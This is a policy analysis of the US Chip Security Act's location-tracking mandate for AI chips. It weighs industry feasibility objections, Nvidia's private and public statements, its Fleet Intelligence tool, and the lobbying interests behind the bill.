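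In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the Chip Security Act's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but it addressed none of these points. It is doubtful that the technology is new. Three months earlier, according to Newsroom America, Nvidia had announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips were in. *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, an article in the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering, describes the methods for showing where a chip goes as "mature", although much of the article is about counterfeiting and the journey from the factory.

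The association's best point is that the system was "untested." Many people had measured internet delays, but nobody had published an attempt to defeat the whole system on AI chips. Still, this was an odd reason to oppose the bill outright, because the association's members were better placed than anyone to arrange such a test. They could have asked Congress to pay for a trial first.

No result could refute the association's claim of "potentially infeasible", and the same is true of the flexHEG designers' confidence that "some variant" of their idea would work. To make its claim checkable, the association would have had to say which requirement its members couldn't meet, for which chips and by what date.

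The argument in Tech Policy Press that tracking is "simply not feasible at scale" at least comes with reasons. The reasons given are that companies install chips inside servers in opaque facilities, and that a chip's location means little without context. A chip in Singapore might be running a US company's cloud service, or it might belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. This is a good objection, much like CSET's point about not knowing who is using a chip. But it concerns the usefulness of the location rather than the feasibility of tracking, and it would be just as strong if an engineer built a perfect location check.

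### What Nvidia reportedly said in private

Representative Bill Foster's account suggests that at least one member of the association, Nvidia, had fewer doubts than the association expressed publicly. In an interview published on 12 November 2026, Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had reacted to technical safeguards with "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) quotes him as saying that "they never put anything in writing".

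This is fairly weak evidence, since a cosponsor of the bill was recalling a conversation that Nvidia hasn't confirmed. Foster told the magazine that he hadn't asked Nvidia's staff why the company wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily. Their answer could have shown whether they were thinking of a cheap software update or a new generation of chips.

If the remark is accurate, it is still informative, because engineers discussing details with a lawmaker have less reason to exaggerate difficulties than a trade association writing a letter of opposition. But the remark doesn't show whether the engineers had smugglers in mind.

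Another drawback of a private reassurance is that nobody can review it. CSET's researchers couldn't check it against Nvidia's designs, and other lawmakers couldn't hold Nvidia to it. A two-page letter stating what each chip could do and which attacks Nvidia had considered would have been more useful to Congress than either the private assurance or the public objection.

### A requirement that became easier to meet

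It is also unclear what "this" referred to, since the bill now accepts several ways of complying. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the version that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. That version would have required "chip security mechanisms" in high-performance AI chips before export. CSIS lists export certificates, periodic check-ins with a server and software-based authentication as possible examples. The bill's supporters said at the time that the technology existed.

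The government seemed less sure what it would ask for. In August 2025 a senior US official said there was discussion about "the types of software or physical changes you could make", according to Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). Software and physical changes differ greatly in cost, and by years in how long they take. If officials were still discussing which they wanted, "the technology exists" could have been true of the software change but not the physical one.

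By November 2026, the bill would have required companies to track chips through facility inspections, company attestations or ping-based signals, according to Newsroom America. An attestation here appears to mean a company's own statement, which is much weaker evidence than a message signed by a chip. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* supports the bill and calls its approach "measured".

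What "feasible" means here depends on which methods the mandate accepts. Inspectors can visit a data centre, and BIS already makes checks overseas. A company can sign a letter. A bill that accepts either method is feasible almost by definition, whatever the state of chip security, and Nvidia's staff could have said "of course" to it without knowing anything about landmarks or keys. "Infeasible" could then apply only to the ping-based option or to inspections on a very large scale.

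Feasibility improved partly because the requirement became broader, which a reader comparing only the labels would miss. If an official announced in 2027 that companies had "successfully implemented chip tracking", that could mean either that servers had timed responses from a million chips or that companies had filled out paperwork for them.

The broader list is partly defensible on technical grounds. CSET also recommends that BIS initially let companies choose any method that meets all four criteria, as inspections and ping-based checks do. A company's attestation about its own chips would surely be hard to count as verifiable, so that option looks more like a concession. A more charitable explanation is that chips already in use may lack the features for a ping-based check, and their owners need some way to comply. In that case, the bill could restrict attestations to older chips.

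Congress had not passed the bill as of late November 2026. Voltgrid News reported that it was one of three chip-security bills senators might add to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, and that lawmakers were still weighing it on 30 November. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Nvidia makes its tool compulsory for some customers

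On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced in a press release that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and Nvidia said it already covered more than 100,000 chips. The announcement was more informative than anything Nvidia had reportedly said to Foster.

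The tool may work on the same principle as the 2024 proposal. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the tool uses communication delays and server data to assess whether chips are where they should be. This makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible when the customer cooperates and has suitable chips.

It shows much less about smugglers, because a company that intends to divert chips isn't a cooperative customer. The release doesn't claim that the tool would stop such a company. Voltgrid News relays a report that a well-resourced adversary could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. The 100,000 chips are also less than a quarter of the number that smugglers took to China in 2024 and 2025, which one estimate puts at 450,000.

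The same article reports that Nvidia supports the signed messages behind Fleet Intelligence only on its newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Brass and Aarne had expected that the security features in existing chips, including the H100, could likely support location checks after a firmware update. Nvidia's choice doesn't prove that the H100 can't support location checks, because the company may have decided not to write the software. But anyone who now makes this claim about "existing chips" should specify which chips they mean.

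The announcement has large gaps as a statement of readiness. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date, no list of covered models and no total number of chips in use, and didn't say what would happen to a company that refused. Nobody outside Nvidia has checked the figure of 100,000. A technical report would have been out of place in the release, but Nvidia could publish one separately, and an independent team could then try to fool the tool.

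### Review, lobbying or bargaining?

Nvidia's announcement came a month after Feldgoise's interview and combines the two methods that CSET approved, Fleet Intelligence and visits to customers' sites to check on shipped chips. Both came before the review, because Fleet Intelligence dates from 2025 and Nvidia says it will "continue" the visits. The announcement therefore doesn't show that Nvidia followed CSET's advice.

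Pressure from lawmakers explains the timing of the new requirement much better than a technical finding does. House lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, behind closed doors for more than 11 hours the day after the announcement, and he faced the Senate Banking Committee two days later. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes him conceding at the Senate hearing that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". The Heritage Foundation had earlier portrayed him as saying there was no evidence that anybody was getting round the controls. NVIDIA's release also mentions working with Congress and the Administration. None of this proves that the hearings caused the new requirement, and according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, the company had begun asking cloud providers in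 the region to join a monitoring programme if they wanted to be official partners.

Supporters of location checks had commercial and political interests too. In February 2026, *The Chip Security Act* (2026), by ASF and GeoComply, which sells location verification, urged Congress to pass the bill and described the technology as already existing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that location checks would let American companies export more chips while BIS concentrates on smugglers, expanding on Brass and Aarne's point about reducing the need for broad export bans. A vendor and a campaign group can be right about the engineering, but neither had much reason to ask whether the check would withstand tampering by an owner with a laboratory. The association similarly had little reason to mention that its largest member was already selling chips with a location tool.

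The public record doesn't show who asked for which methods in the bill's list. The association's opposition, the vendor's support and ordinary negotiation between lawmakers could each have shaped it. CSET's interview came too late to explain the association's position in March, though CSET's researchers may have talked to congressional staff long before they published. The record doesn't link the change to review, and company attestations are the part a technical reviewer is least likely to have requested.

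IAPS's higher server estimate is the best candidate for a change that came from technical work, because its range is very close to the landmark counts in the studies cited by the seven-professor memo, but this similarity doesn't establish a link. If there is one, IAPS could say so in one sentence on the page that still lists the whole system at under $1 million.

Foster plans to propose a stricter rule in 2027. Newsroom America reports that he told MIT Technology Review he wants advanced chips to need a licence to operate, which somebody would verify before a chip could connect. CSET's favourable judgement doesn't cover this proposal. A failed licence check could shut down an honest company's data centre, whereas a failed location check gives an investigator a lead. A smuggler who defeats the licence check also has a working chip. Ansari put licensing built into hardware among the mechanisms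 that still need years of development, so Foster's bill will need its own feasibility review, preferably before he hears any assurance from Nvidia that it can be done.
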